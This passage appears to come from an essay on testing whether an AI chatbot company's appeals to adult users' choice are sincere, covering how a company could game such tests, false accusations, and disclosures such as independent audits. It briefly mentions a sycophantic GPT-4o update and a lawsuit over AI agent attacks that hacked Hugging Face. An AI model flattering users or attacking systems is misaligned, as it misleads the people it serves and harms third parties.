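The comparison favours the syringe exchange in some respects. A chatbot company supplies the product in dispute, whereas an exchange doesn't supply the drugs and usually gains nothing when people inject more often. An exchange whose grant depended on the number of syringes it handed out would deserve closer scrutiny. It is reasonable to expect a company to notice when its income depends on a choice it claims to respect, even if it can't be expected to give up making money.

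Harm reduction can pass the tests and still be a bad policy. Some opponents think it makes drug use easier to continue. If they were right, the staff would be sincere but mistaken, and only research on infections, deaths and drug use could show the mistake.

### Gaming and false alarms

A company that knew about these tests could prepare for them by publishing broad principles early, writing thoughtful memos for its records, and promising to change its policy in response to evidence that nobody would collect. The tests of timing, match and response to evidence are the easiest to fake because they depend on what the company says.

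Consistency, investment and uptake are harder to fake because they cost money. Faking them also matters less, because users still get a clear warning and an easy way back even if the provider paid for them only to impress its critics. Summers thinks a pretended reason can even become a real one. He imagines someone who stops eating meat because his best friend did, tells people he did it for ethical reasons, and gradually comes to act for those reasons. He also argues that anyone who gives a reason for one act endorses that reason for similar acts. A company that says it trusts adults has therefore given critics a standard to hold it to, whatever its motive.

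Honest companies will fail some of the tests. If each test wrongly failed an honest company 20% of the time, and the errors were independent, the company would have about a 21% chance (0.8^7) of passing all seven and a 79% chance of failing at least one. The 20% is invented, and in practice errors would tend to occur together, but one failure still proves very little. Several failures on tests that rely on different kinds of evidence mean more.

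Critics have motives too. A plaintiff's lawyer usually gets paid only if the company loses, and an attorney general may be running for office. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that people who quickly accuse others of rationalizing may be doing it themselves, because the accusation gives them an excuse to ignore an argument. People tend to see more bias in others than in themselves, and intelligent people seem no less prone to this. Someone who concludes that OpenAI fails the consistency test should ask whether he would have reached the same verdict on a company he admired.

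Accusing someone of rationalizing can also damage discussion. If each side thinks the other is rationalizing, each will trust the other less and will see the other's distrust as further proof of bias. A critic can often avoid this by first arguing about whether the reason is sound. If it isn't, the critic may not need to discuss motives.

### Disclosures that would make the tests usable

The results of the match and reversal tests are all unknown because the evidence is inside OpenAI. Whistleblowers have supplied some of it. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' complaints rely on several whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs, who indicate that the company should have known about dangers in its products. But whistleblowers are not a random sample of employees, and they may have seen only part of a decision.

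Even a state government may struggle to get documents from an AI company. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports on California's suit over the hacking of Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and had published its own technical report and an independent one. No court has tested California's allegations, and the case is not about chatbot conversations. But a report that a company chooses to publish can't replace the records an investigator asks for, because the company decides what goes into it.

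A provider that wanted outsiders to believe its appeals to choice could disclose:

- the reasons for each major decision about what users may do, dated when it made the decision, with any serious objections from staff or advisers
- the test results or harm rates that would make it change a policy, announced before it collects the data
- how many people use its protective tools, such as parental controls and break reminders, and how often those tools work
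- which limits users can change, and whose interests each limit serves
- what it changed after each serious incident, and whether the change reduced the danger
- the limits on liability that it accepts from its own suppliers

OpenAI already does part of this. Its Model Spec shows which rules users can change, and the company admitted in its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update that some testers had doubts. Figures on parental controls would be among the easiest to add because they don't have to identify anyone.

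Some of the other records contain private conversations or trade secrets. An independent auditor could read those in confidence and publish only whether they match the company's stated reasons. Meta's settlement with the states similarly relies on an auditor to check Meta's compliance. The auditor would need the power to choose which records to see, and funding that the company couldn't cut off.

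Disclosure can also make employees less candid in what they write. If they expect strangers to read their memos, they may stop writing down their doubts, or copy a lawyer into every message hoping to keep it confidential. A rule requiring companies to record their reasons for major decisions at the time they make them would reduce this problem, because missing records would then count against the company.
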